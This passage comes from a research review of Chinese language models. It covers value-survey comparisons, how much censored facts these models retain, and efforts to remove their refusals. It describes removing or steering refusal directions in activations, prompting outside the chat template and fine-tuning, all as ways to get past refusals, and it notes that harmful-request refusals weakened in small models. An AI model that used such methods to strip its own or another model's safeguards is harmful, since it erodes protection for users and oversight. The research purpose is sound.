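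Haslett and colleagues compared each participant's answers with those each model gave in the participant's language without being assigned a nationality. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese participants was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones (about 0.285 versus 0.315). On the moral foundations questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and the model's country of origin made no detectable difference (*p* > 0.7).

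The language of the questions mattered more than the model's country of origin. In an analysis that included the assigned nationalities, asking the World Values Survey questions in a participant's own language raised the similarity between the model's answers and the participant's by 0.042. Giving the model the participant's nationality raised it by 0.038, and using a model from the participant's country raised it by 0.008. When given a Chinese identity, the American models came slightly closer to Chinese participants than the Chinese models did.

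The researchers removed items in turn and recalculated the scores to find out which ones caused the gap. In the invented example, removing corporal punishment changes the similarities to 0.87 for A and 0.83 for B, so that one item accounts for nearly all the difference. In the real data, removing the six statements about care closed about a third of the gap on the moral foundations questionnaire. American participants and the models rated these statements highest, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings.

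The four World Values Survey questions with the largest effects on the result were about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Removing any one of them closed at most a tenth of the gap. Chinese participants were less accepting than Americans of homosexuality and casual sex, and more accepting of the other two. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

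### What the result says about the mandate

The study by Haslett and colleagues shows that training under the mandate has not made Chinese models' general values resemble those of the Chinese public. They conclude that the models tend to reinforce American values despite the Chinese government's directive. That conclusion judges compliance by the opinions of ordinary Chinese people, but the law requires models to uphold official values. A model can do that even if its answers about casual sex differ from those of most Chinese citizens.

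The results offer less evidence about values closer to the government's concerns. Of the six moral foundations, loyalty and authority are the closest to those concerns. Removing either one widened the gap, so the models were somewhat closer to Chinese participants on these two than on the rest of the questionnaire. But Chinese and American models did not differ overall. If Chinese training strengthened loyalty or authority, the effect was too small to change the pattern across the 36 items.

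The World Values Survey also asks about political systems and security, but Haslett and colleagues left those questions out because some lacked answers from Chinese participants. Their 19 questions therefore exclude the topics on which the mandate would be most likely to have an effect.

Refusals narrowed the comparison further. The researchers excluded five models from the main analysis of the World Values Survey because each declined at least one question, such as one on abortion, in all 20 runs. Two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5) and three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), which left eight Chinese and seven American models.

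The 0.03 effect of origin is uncertain because there are so few models. The regression used roughly 77,000 participant-model pairs as its data, which makes the effect look very precise, but one or two unusual models could produce a difference of that size. The lean towards American answers doesn't have this problem, because every model showed it.

The models' lean toward American answers on the moral foundations questionnaire may come partly from the human samples. Even the Chinese participants' average answers resembled those of individual Americans slightly more than those of individual Chinese participants, so Americans seem to be easier to match. But Haslett and colleagues found that this gap was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average.

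The paper suggests several causes for the rest: about half of all web text is in English, Chinese developers may have trained on the output of American models, and training a model to be harmless may itself raise the model's ratings for care. Web text would have its effect mostly in base training, and harmlessness training would have its effect in post-training. The study tested no base models, so its results can't separate the effects of these two stages.

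### Political questions from the same survey

A Chinese model will answer many of the political questions that Haslett and colleagues left out. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-235B and three American models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, including 20 on democracy and government and 14 on trust and institutions. Qwen gave a usable answer to at least 96 percent of the questions under every form of prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 79 to 86 percent.

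The researchers tested how the prompt affects a model's answers. They measured the distance between those answers and the answers of people in 13 groups defined by language and country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with plain English prompts, changing only the language moved Qwen's answers 0.034 further from the human ones, while asking how someone from the country in question would answer moved them 0.034 closer. China was among the countries for which asking this helped most. A model can therefore have usable information about Chinese opinion and still answer differently when asked for its own.

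Asking Qwen for a prediction made its answers on both democracy and trust slightly less accurate, on average across the 13 groups. This shows a weakness in predicting people, but it doesn't show whether Qwen's own answers favour the Chinese political system. A more direct test of that would be to compare Qwen's plain answers to these 34 questions with those of the American models.

### The official values as everyday dilemmas

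Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the values on the official list more directly in *Following the Whispers of Values*. They call these values "Chinese Social Values", but the twelve terms are the same. For each value, they had GPT-4o-mini write 200 short dilemmas with two possible actions, one that upholds the value and one that violates it. For example, a dilemma about dedication sets personal interests against social responsibilities. The score is how strongly a model supports the action that upholds the value.

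Of the four models tested, the French model Mistral 7B gave the most support to most of the values, and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B gave the least. The other two were Meta's LLaMA 3 and the Chinese model InternLM3. If training under the mandate had taught these values in general form, the Chinese models should have scored highest.

An American model wrote the dilemmas, and the action that violates a value is usually selfish or short-sighted. The test may therefore measure ordinary decency, which developers everywhere train for, more than what the Communist Party means by the values on its official list. The list's "democracy", for instance, is compatible with one-party rule. Patriotism was one of the less supported values in English but received more support in Chinese. All four models took the test in both languages, so this looks more like an effect of Chinese text than of any one developer's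 training.

### Debate statements, and a difference between Qwen and DeepSeek

Some studies find that models reflect their country of origin. Haslett and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which ChatGLM-2 and Ernie expressed collectivist values while GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist ones. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with four newer models.

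One study asked two Chinese and two American models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". It scored the answers on six cultural dimensions that the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare countries. Opposing a ban on unpaid internships, for example, counts as accepting unequal power, and China scores higher than the United States on that dimension. As groups, the Chinese and American models differed in the same directions as the two populations.

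This group result is weak because Negru and colleagues used only the statements on which the groups had disagreed and then stretched the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, which makes any difference look large. The same four models also helped label which dimension each statement measured and in which direction, although human checkers mostly agreed with the labels.

The averages over all relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to +2, are more informative. For these averages, the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese.

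| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | +0.15 | +0.35 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Motivation towards achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | +0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | +0.18 | +1.09 | +1.00 | +0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | +0.02 | +0.11 | −0.70 |

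Negru and colleagues say that Qwen closely matches Chinese culture on every dimension and that DeepSeek does not. The table supports the claim about DeepSeek better than the claim about Qwen. Qwen differs clearly from both American models on achievement and indulgence. On unequal power and individualism, it is within 0.06 of GPT-4.1, closer than the two American models are to each other (0.42 and 0.20). On the other two dimensions, Qwen falls between the American models.

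DeepSeek's updated R1, which evaded nearly all of SpeechMap.ai's questions about China when asked in Chinese, scores close to Llama on most dimensions. A model can evidently follow the official line on sensitive topics almost without exception and still answer everyday social questions much like an American model in the same language. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have had an international audience in mind, but training on American models' output could also explain the similarity.

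Qwen2.5's chat version also favoured China in Bladon and Bent's disputes, so the model may have absorbed something broader than a set of positions. But its most distinctive score here is for restraint over indulgence, on questions such as whether marijuana should be as accessible as alcohol. China's strict drug policy could explain this, but safety training also commonly makes models cautious about drugs.

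### Training a model on Chinese survey answers

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on the Chinese public's survey answers and tested it on one World Values Survey question, about how important God is in the respondent's life on a scale from 1 to 10. In China the average answer is 2.8, and 52 percent of people answer 1. The American average is 6.7.

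Qwen answered 100 times as each of 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. On average, its answers as Chinese people would have to move 0.436 of the maximum distance along the scale, or nearly four points, to match those of real Chinese respondents. This was the worst match between any of three models and any of three countries, because Qwen tended to answer 7 or 8 even when it was supposed to be Chinese.

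Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained the model on 1,003 answers that five groups of Chinese men had given to questions unrelated to religion. The match worsened for four of the five groups and stayed the same for the fifth. The change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.094), but the match also worsened for 16 of the 18 other Chinese groups.

The researchers attribute this to post-training. Annotators may have preferred respectful answers about religion, and further training could not change how the model answered. This is a guess, because they did not test a base model. Alternatively, the new training may have taught the model to give certain numbers regardless of the question. A Polish model that they trained on Americans' answers also moved towards higher numbers, which brought it closer to Americans but made its match with Chinese people 50 percent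 worse.

The state mandate is probably not the source of Qwen's answers. The Communist Party is officially atheist, so when Qwen gives God a 7 while answering as a Chinese pensioner, it departs from the Party's view as well as the pensioner's. However, this result covers only one question, and it measures how well a small model imitates people rather than the values it expresses as itself.

### The missing comparison of base and chat models

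Apparently no one has published a Chinese base model's ordinary survey answers alongside those of its chat version. The closest study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), covers base and chat versions of four Qwen models, two Llama models and Mistral 7B. It compares the models' internal activations and how easily the researchers could change their answers.

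For each of five moral foundations, Yu and colleagues averaged a model's activations on short scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The result is a direction, a pattern in the activations that separates the two kinds of text. They then measured how well each direction separated Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about its foundation from posts only about social convention. The directions separated the posts for all five foundations in all seven base models, and did so best in Qwen2.5-7B. The separation was weaker for every foundation in Qwen2.5-7B's chat version, whereas post-training strengthened it for care in Llama 3.1 8B.

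They also gave the models the moral foundations questionnaire while adding these directions to the activations. The Qwen base models' answers shifted two to four times as far as those of the chat versions, whereas for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral the chat versions' answers shifted further. Post-training therefore seems to have made Qwen's moral answers harder to shift, but this doesn't show whether it made those answers more American, more Chinese or neither.

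*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei 2026) offers a better template, though it mainly studies an American model. It follows Meta's base model Llama 3.1 70B through three successive stages of post-training, which produced the Tulu 3 models. Each version received descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries and predicted their answers. The base model's predictions varied 1.22 times as much as the real answers. After the first stage, which trained the model on example responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The later stages changed little. The ratio fell further for non-Western countries (from 1.22 to 0.43) than for Western ones (from 1.21 to 0.81). Ziaei also tested Qwen 3.5 9B and calls it "unaligned", but it is a chat model, so the test doesn't provide a similar before-and-after comparison for a Chinese model.

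A test of a Chinese model would have to meet several conditions:

- **A Western pair for comparison.** Post-training changes Western models too. The effect of Chinese training is the shift from base to chat in a Chinese model minus the same shift in a Western one, and it would take several pairs of each to rule out the habits of a single company.
- **Questions of both kinds.** The survey should combine positions on sensitive topics, values remote from politics, and values in between, such as patriotism, obedience and trust in government. It would not need answers from Chinese participants, because the base model is the point of comparison. The political questions that Haslett and colleagues had to omit could therefore go back in.
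- **The same way of reading answers.** Yu and colleagues multiply each possible rating by the probability the model gives it and add up the results, which works for both versions. Researchers would still need to run the chat model with and without its template, and to reverse the scale in half the questions in case a model prefers certain numbers.
- **A check for empty answers.** A base model that gives all five ratings equal probability scores 3.0 on every item. Standardising would then stretch tiny random differences into what looks like a full set of values. Rewording the questions would show whether the pattern is stable.
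- **Spread as well as averages.** In Ziaei's test, the first stage of post-training removed half of the variation in the answers and barely changed their accuracy, so a comparison of averages alone could miss a large effect.

To find which stage is responsible, researchers would also need model versions saved between the steps of post-training, as Ziaei had for Tulu 3. Even a base version trained without assistant data may be hard to get, since Alibaba has mixed such data into the base training of some Qwen models.

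## Whether a model still holds the facts it withholds

A chat model that leaves the Tiananmen killings out of an answer may have learned about them in base training and then been trained not to mention them. Or it may have learned very little about them, because Chinese developers filter their training text. The user sees the same answer in both cases, but reversing the later training can only bring out facts that the model's weights contain.

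### Suppressed and missing knowledge

Knowledge of a fact is suppressed if a model can state the fact under some conditions but doesn't in normal use. It is missing if the model can't state the fact under any conditions, except by a lucky guess. "Knowledge" here means only that the model's weights make the correct text probable in some context.

Suppressed knowledge is much easier to demonstrate than missing knowledge. One correct, specific answer is enough, as long as the question didn't contain the fact, the researchers didn't add it through training, and the model couldn't look it up or guess it. If a model names the Goddess of Democracy, the statue that students put up in Tiananmen Square in 1989, it must have learned the name somewhere. But a model that says Chinese policies have restricted Uyghur culture may have inferred this from a question about how those policies affected the culture.

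A hundred failed attempts to elicit a fact don't prove that the model lacks it, because another way of asking might work. Researchers could show that a gap is plausible by also asking about harmless events that are equally well known. If the model described those correctly and failed on sensitive ones under every condition, filtered training text would be a likely cause.

An early sign of suppressed knowledge came within days of R1's release. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025) compared two responses from DeepSeek to a question about the Tiananmen protests. In one, the chatbot said it wasn't sure how to approach this type of question and offered to talk about mathematics. The researchers obtained the other by intervening in R1's written reasoning, and in it the model described the demands of students and workers, the declaration of martial law and a large number of casualties. Rager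 and Bau saw "a wide gulf between what an AI says, and what an AI knows".

A filter on DeepSeek's website may have produced the first response, so the comparison is imperfect. But neither the question nor the intervention supplied the details in the second response, so R1 must have learned them in training.

### A test set of withheld facts

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, examined the question with many more facts. They used Chinese chat models to compare methods for getting honest answers out of a model and for detecting false ones. Earlier studies had mostly used models that researchers deliberately trained to lie, which may behave differently from models that, like the Chinese ones, became dishonest in ordinary production.

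GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, the Dalai Lama, COVID and Xi Jinping. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. GPT-4.1 then scored the answers from 0 (false) to 100 (correct), with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept 100 questions with very low average scores, taking between two and ten from each topic. They used ten of these to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test.

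A question that Qwen3 always refused would have scored 50 and probably been left out of the set. The set therefore consists mainly of questions that Qwen3 answered falsely at least some of the time. This makes it useful for studying suppressed knowledge, but not for measuring how often Qwen3 censors ordinary questions.

To find out what a full answer would contain, Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into separate claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Google's Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. The facts for a question about the symbols people use to remember 4 June 1989 include candles and the image of Tank Man, who stood in front of a column of tanks.

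AI models did the writing, checking and grading, so the list reflects what American models agree on. That is a small problem for well-documented events such as the Tiananmen killings, but it could matter more for COVID, where some claims may be contested.

Even in normal chat, Qwen3-32B often produced the facts. The average answer contained 45 percent of them, although 37 percent of answers also contradicted at least one. Across ten answers to each question, it stated 69 percent of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. It usually gave false answers about the Uyghurs but occasionally gave a truthful one. A model that had never learned the facts couldn't state them this often, so Qwen3-32B must be suppressing much of what it leaves out of a given answer.

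### More facts outside the usual chat format

Casademunt and colleagues also had the models continue plain text without the chat template. The table shows the share of facts that each model stated correctly more often than it contradicted, and the share that it contradicted more often, over ten responses to each question. The model never mentioned most of the remaining facts.

| Model | Stated, normal chat | Contradicted, normal chat | Stated, plain text | Contradicted, plain text |
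|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 22.2% | 85.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 43.8% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 24.8% | 86.7% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 32.2% | 80.5% | 7.2% |

(Qwen3-VL-8B is a smaller reasoning model that also handles images.)

The change was largest for R1-0528, the version of R1 that gave almost no complete answers in SpeechMap.ai's Chinese test. It stated about a quarter of the facts in chat and 87 percent in plain text.

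Part of the increase comes from length, at least for the two smaller Qwen models, which wrote more in plain text and so had more room for facts. Length can't explain all of it, because these models contradicted far fewer facts despite also having more room for errors. Besides lacking the template, the plain text signalled that an unbiased answer was wanted, and the models sometimes presented false statements as what a censored chatbot would say. They may therefore have been writing as a different speaker. This matters little for whether the weights contain the facts, because a change of speaker can't give a model specific information it lacks, such as the name of a statue.

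The models also revealed more in normal chat format when unrelated factual questions and answers came before the sensitive question. R1-0528 then stated 92 percent of the facts, and in its reasoning it often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions. Earlier exchanges helped even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the effect of censorship training may weaken in longer conversations. Telling the models to be honest helped much less. It raised the share of facts Qwen3-32B stated to 76 percent and had almost no effect on Qwen3-VL-8B.

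The researchers argue that the facts must have come from inside the models, because none of their methods used material about the sensitive topics. One method was fine-tuning on general honesty examples, after which Qwen3-VL-8B stated 73 percent of the facts. The argument is convincing for specific names and events, but less so for general criticisms that a model could guess.

The facts that never appeared are harder to interpret. In plain text, Qwen3-32B failed to mention 7 percent of all the facts and Qwen3-VL-8B 17 percent. The smaller model may have learned less, its developer may have filtered the facts out, or the method may have failed to elicit them. GPT-4.1 mini stated 98 percent, but the facts came from its own answers, which favored it. All 12 topics are sensitive, so the test can't show how many comparable facts about harmless subjects the Qwen models would miss.

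### Models as judges of their own answers

A model that has learned the facts should be able to recognize that some of its answers are false. Casademunt and colleagues showed the Qwen3 models their own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of false answers a model flags and the share of true answers it accepts. Guessing scores 50 percent.

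Qwen3-32B flagged 81 percent of its false answers and 8 percent of its true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 86.3 percent. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 percent on the same answers. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged nearly all of its false answers but also 29 percent of its true ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83.2 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. The claim that a censored model can judge its answers almost as well as an uncensored one therefore fits the larger model better. All these scores would probably be lower if the researchers had included answers that were hard to classify as true or false.

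The results were worse when the researchers asked each model directly whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements. Qwen3-32B fell to 75.3 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 34.4 percent, worse than guessing, because it reported faults in about half of its true answers and only a fifth of its false ones. Missing knowledge can't explain this drop, because each model had the same weights and was judging the same kind of answers as before, except that the answers were now presented as its own.

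A model might also flag false answers because of their tone. Party phrases are easy to recognise, and a model could have learned to associate them with unreliable text without learning what happened in Xinjiang. The labelling test is therefore weaker evidence of suppressed knowledge than the specific facts the models stated.

### Directions and probes

Some researchers look for suppressed knowledge in a model's activations. At each layer, or processing step, Qwen3-8B represents the latest token as a list of 4,096 numbers. Frank recorded these lists for 24 prompts on sensitive topics and 24 matched controls, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

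*v* = mean activation on sensitive prompts − mean activation on controls

The result is a direction, like those that Yu and colleagues computed for moral foundations. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, averaging (5, 2) for sensitive prompts and (1, 2) for controls. The difference is (4, 0), so the direction lies entirely along the first activation. A new prompt with activations (6, 3) would have a component of 6 along that direction. Removing the component would leave (0, 3), and the model would continue its computation with those values.

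A probe is a simple classifier that sorts prompts by the activations they produce in a model. Frank's probes separated the sensitive prompts from the controls with 100 percent accuracy in all nine models, at every layer tested. These scores do not show that the models have a special mechanism for political content, because probes that separated food from technology in Qwen3-8B also scored 100 percent, as did probes that Frank trained on the same political prompts with randomly shuffled labels.

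A probe has one weight for each number in the activations. Fitting 4,096 weights to 48 prompts means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, so some set of weights will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless.

A useful probe has to work on prompts it wasn't trained on. When Frank tested the probes this way, accuracy was about 50 percent with shuffled labels and 73 to 100 percent with the real ones. In a stricter test, Frank trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, such as Tibet. At the best layer in each model, accuracy averaged between 94 and 100 percent. Frank chose those layers after seeing the results, which inflates the scores for some models. GLM-4 averaged 95 percent at its best layer but 79 percent in its middle and later layers.

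The models therefore represent these topics in a way that lets a probe generalise, but this doesn't mean they censor them. Probes reached 99 percent on both Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B gave official-line answers to almost every question in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B also represented the topics distinctly, yet it refused none of the questions in English. The controls were about other countries, so the probes may have partly learned to recognise China.

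Casademunt and colleagues trained probes that give better evidence of what the models know. The training examples paired statements with a request for either accurate or false information. On the Qwen3 models' answers about sensitive topics, these probes separated true from false with a balanced accuracy of 71.3 percent for Qwen3-32B and 82.7 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers chose the probes partly by how well they did on the ten development questions, which may have raised the scores a little. Even so, the probes can't have succeeded by recognising the topic, because their training examples had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

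### What happens when researchers change the activations

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by changing the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the answer changes.

Frank removed the political direction from four models. According to the paper, three of them (GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini) then gave accurate answers, which would mean that the facts had been there all along. A human reader classified 32 answers from these models in each condition:

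| Condition | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive in China's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.9% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| Political direction removed | 53.1% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| Safety direction removed | 43.8% | 34.4% | 15.6% |

The safety direction comes from prompts about subjects such as violence and cybercrime, compared with harmless ones.

The table doesn't support the paper's claim that removing the political direction restores the truth. The number of accurate or partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24 out of 32, a difference that could easily be chance, and removing the safety direction raised it to 25. There was also little withheld information to recover from these models, since Phi-4-mini is American and human readers found no official-line answers from GLM-4 even in Chinese.

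Frank has stronger evidence on refusals. Qwen3-8B refused nearly all prompts about Tiananmen before a direction computed from such prompts was removed, and none afterward. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formal language, changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points in any of five models. But removing a direction computed from eight topics together reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from about 24 to 18 percent. Refusals on different topics may not share a single direction, or averaging across topics may blur the directions they have.

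Casademunt and colleagues provide better evidence that an intervention can get a model to state facts it withholds. They computed a direction from the same unrelated true and false material they used for their probes, and added it to the model's activations. Qwen3-32B then stated 84.9 percent of the facts, up from 68.8 percent, and contradicted 9.9 percent, down from 22.2 percent. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share stated rose from 26.5 to 39.5 percent, still well below the share it revealed in plain text.

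### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

With the political direction removed, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but, unlike Frank's other models, substituted other events for the ones in the questions, such as Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Of its 96 answers, 1 percent were accurate.

Frank writes that 72 percent of the answers named a wrong event or date. In the paper's breakdown, 39 percent named a wrong event and 20 percent a wrong date, or 59 percent in total. The total reaches about 72 percent only if it includes the 14 percent that were vague and lost the topic. Another 19 percent were incoherent.

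Frank concludes that in Qwen3-8B the direction carries facts about the events as well as a signal to censor, so removing it destroys both. There are at least two other explanations. Since the sensitive prompts were about China and the controls were about other places, the direction probably also encodes that the question is about China. Without this, the model might well describe a famous event from elsewhere. Frank also subtracted more than the whole component in these tests, which reverses the signal instead of setting it to zero. Removing the safety direction produced nearly as much incoherent text (15 percent) but no wrong events, so general damage to the model can't explain all of those errors.

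None of this shows that Qwen3-8B lacks the facts. An intervention can break a model's ability to retrieve a fact, so a false answer afterwards is weak evidence of what the model had learned.

### Censorship and ordinary safety training

Frank compared the political and safety directions by cosine similarity, the measure Haslett and colleagues used for survey answers. In Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-7B, Phi-4-mini and Yi-1.5-9B, the similarity was close to zero at almost every depth. This suggests that political refusals and refusals to help with crimes use different internal mechanisms, so it may be possible to remove one without the other.

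GLM-4 reached 0.93 in its early layers when Frank computed the political direction from a narrow set of prompts, but only 0.16 at the same layer with a broader set. The estimate for Yi fell from an earlier 0.83, based on eight pairs of safety prompts, to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Both results are reasons to treat a single high figure with caution.

A similarity near zero doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. In Qwen3-8B, removing the safety direction changed the political answers even though it was almost unrelated to the political direction. Frank writes that this removed the censorship, but the breakdown of answers still shows 35 percent refusals and 23 percent evasions.

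Model size may also matter. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, shifted the activations of three Qwen3 models away from refusal on 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics, counting answers that repeated the official line as refusals. In the 80-billion-weight model, the refusal rate fell from 92 to 24 percent, and the model still refused 99 percent of harmful requests on a separate safety test. In the two 4-billion-weight models, political refusals fell to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98 to 78 percent in one and from 99 to 55 percent in the other. The researchers think small models represent different kinds of refusal in similar ways.

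The larger model's score on engineering questions dropped from 77 to 68 percent, so the direction must have affected more than refusal. García-Ferrero and colleagues didn't check whether the new answers were true. They point out that the method can only bring out knowledge a model already has, and report that even the models that refused most had learned a good deal about the sensitive topics, including opposing views.

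### Disagreement over which layers matter

Frank found that interventions worked best at roughly 40 to 65 percent of a model's depth. Frank suggests that the early layers detect the topic, the middle layers determine the response, and the response is settled by the late layers. But Frank also gives the range as layers 10 to 18, which fits those percentages only in the shortest of the four models, which has 28 layers. In a 40-layer model, layers 10 to 18 would be at 25 to 45 percent of the depth.

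García-Ferrero and colleagues found the refusal signal in the deeper layers, with a peak at layer 42 of the 80-billion-weight model. They measured how closely each layer's activations tracked the model's tendency to refuse, whereas Frank measured where a change most affected the answer. Both findings could be right. If the refusal is settled in the middle layers, the later layers will show it clearly, but a change there may come too late to alter the answer. The models also differ in size and design, and no one appears to have made both measurements on the same model.

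García-Ferrero and colleagues also found that the refusal direction is spread over many of the numbers in an activation, and they present this as a complication for earlier work that traced refusal to a single direction. The two findings are compatible, because moving along a single direction can change many of those numbers at once.

### Features that one model has and another lacks

Directions from one model don't work in another. Frank took the political direction from Qwen3-8B and applied it to GLM-4, whose activations are lists of numbers of the same length. Its similarity to GLM-4's own direction was 0.004, and GLM-4's refusals went from 5 out of 48 to 4. Frank takes this as a sign that each company's training organises censorship differently, but almost any concept would give much the same result, because the hundredth number in Qwen3-8B's list has no particular relation to the hundredth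 in GLM-4's. A fair comparison first needs a way to translate between the two models.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a crosscoder for Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations of two models from a shared list of features, which are directions that are usually active for one kind of content. They reserved a small part of the list for features that could help rebuild only Qwen's activations, and another small part for features that could help rebuild only Llama's.

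One feature that appeared only in Qwen's part concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen3-8B normally refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they weakened it. Claude Opus 4.1's ratings of the answers to 30 prompts showed the same pattern. The feature had almost no effect in Llama, even after the researchers translated it with a separately trained map between the two models.

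This broad feature appeared in every crosscoder training run, while narrower ones, for subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong, appeared in only some. A similar feature appeared in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B in a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. This is only a partial replication, because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B.

The finding also casts doubt on Frank's explanation for the Pearl Harbor answers. Both studies used Qwen3-8B. Weakening the crosscoder's feature led to a more truthful answer, while removing Frank's direction led to invented ones. If the signal to censor and the facts were inseparable in this model, both interventions should have damaged its knowledge. It seems more likely that Frank's direction contained too much besides censorship. However, Claude rated the answers only on coherence and how closely they followed the Party's account, and didn't check them against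 a list of facts.

Most of the features the crosscoder assigned to only one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked out the political ones by searching the feature descriptions for anything concerning, and earlier work had led them to expect censorship. They also found an American exceptionalism feature in Llama that made the model claim the United States was superior to other countries. They don't say whether either feature came from deliberate training or from the training text.

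### Which models the activation-matching study compared

In the activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues, Chinese political topics stood out more than any other group of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B.

The paper's appendix is inconsistent about which models the study examined. One part lists the Qwen and DeepSeek models under the heading "base models" and stresses that neither had been trained to follow instructions. The same part then describes matching a Qwen base model to the chat version, and a later part names the chat version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the model examined. The Llama 2 control also compared a base model with its chat version, so it is more likely that the study did the same for Qwen.

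For DeepSeek, the appendix names only a base model, DeepSeek-LLM 7B, and doesn't specify what the researchers compared it with. If they examined the base model, DeepSeek's weaker result is not evidence about post-training. In one place, the paper also describes the Qwen result as strong evidence of deliberate training, despite its own warning about inferring intent.

Even for Qwen, the study doesn't show whether the model still holds the facts. The researchers measured activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. A large difference at that point could appear in a model that had learned to suppress a fact or in one whose post-training had damaged its memory of the event.

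### Taiwan's answer to a question about Kosovo

The base version of Qwen3.5-9B can state the withheld facts. An anonymous, AI-assisted analysis of the model reports that it once answered a question about Kosovo as if the question were about Taiwan. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and China doesn't recognise it.

If other researchers can reproduce the Kosovo answer, it would suggest that questions about disputed statehood can trigger the official line on Taiwan even when they concern another place. The model would then be responding more to the kind of question than to what it had learned about the territory. But a single example from an unnamed author is weak evidence, and a 9-billion-parameter model can also confuse two subjects for reasons unrelated to value training. Asking about Western Sahara, Abkhazia and Northern Cyprus would show whether the Kosovo answer was part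 of a pattern.

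## Further fine-tuning to remove refusals and the official line

Many Chinese chat models can give facts that they normally leave out of their answers, so further training might get them to include those facts routinely. Other developers have tried this since 2024, and some advertise the result as "uncensored". A retrained model is a Chinese chat model that someone other than its developer has fine-tuned to remove refusals and official-line answers.

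Such a model should pass four tests:

1. It answers questions on sensitive topics.
2. Its answers are accurate.
3. It doesn't replace the Chinese government's line with another government's.
4. It keeps its other abilities and still refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime.

The companies that publish retrained models have mostly measured whether the models answer and can still reason, which doesn't show that the answers are true. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 2 refused to answer in English when asked about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. In Chinese it answered with a story about a woman who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s, which would score better than the English response if only refusals were counted.

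### An early attempt with Qwen 2

That example comes from Leonard Lin's *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (2024). Lin was training Japanese-language models and wanted to know whether Qwen 2 would be a good starting point. He collected about 95 questions that the 7-billion-parameter chat version reliably refused to answer in English, on subjects such as Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and the Great Firewall.

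Lin then tried to reduce refusals without fine-tuning, by editing the model's weights to remove a refusal direction from its activations. The refusal rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about 20 percent.

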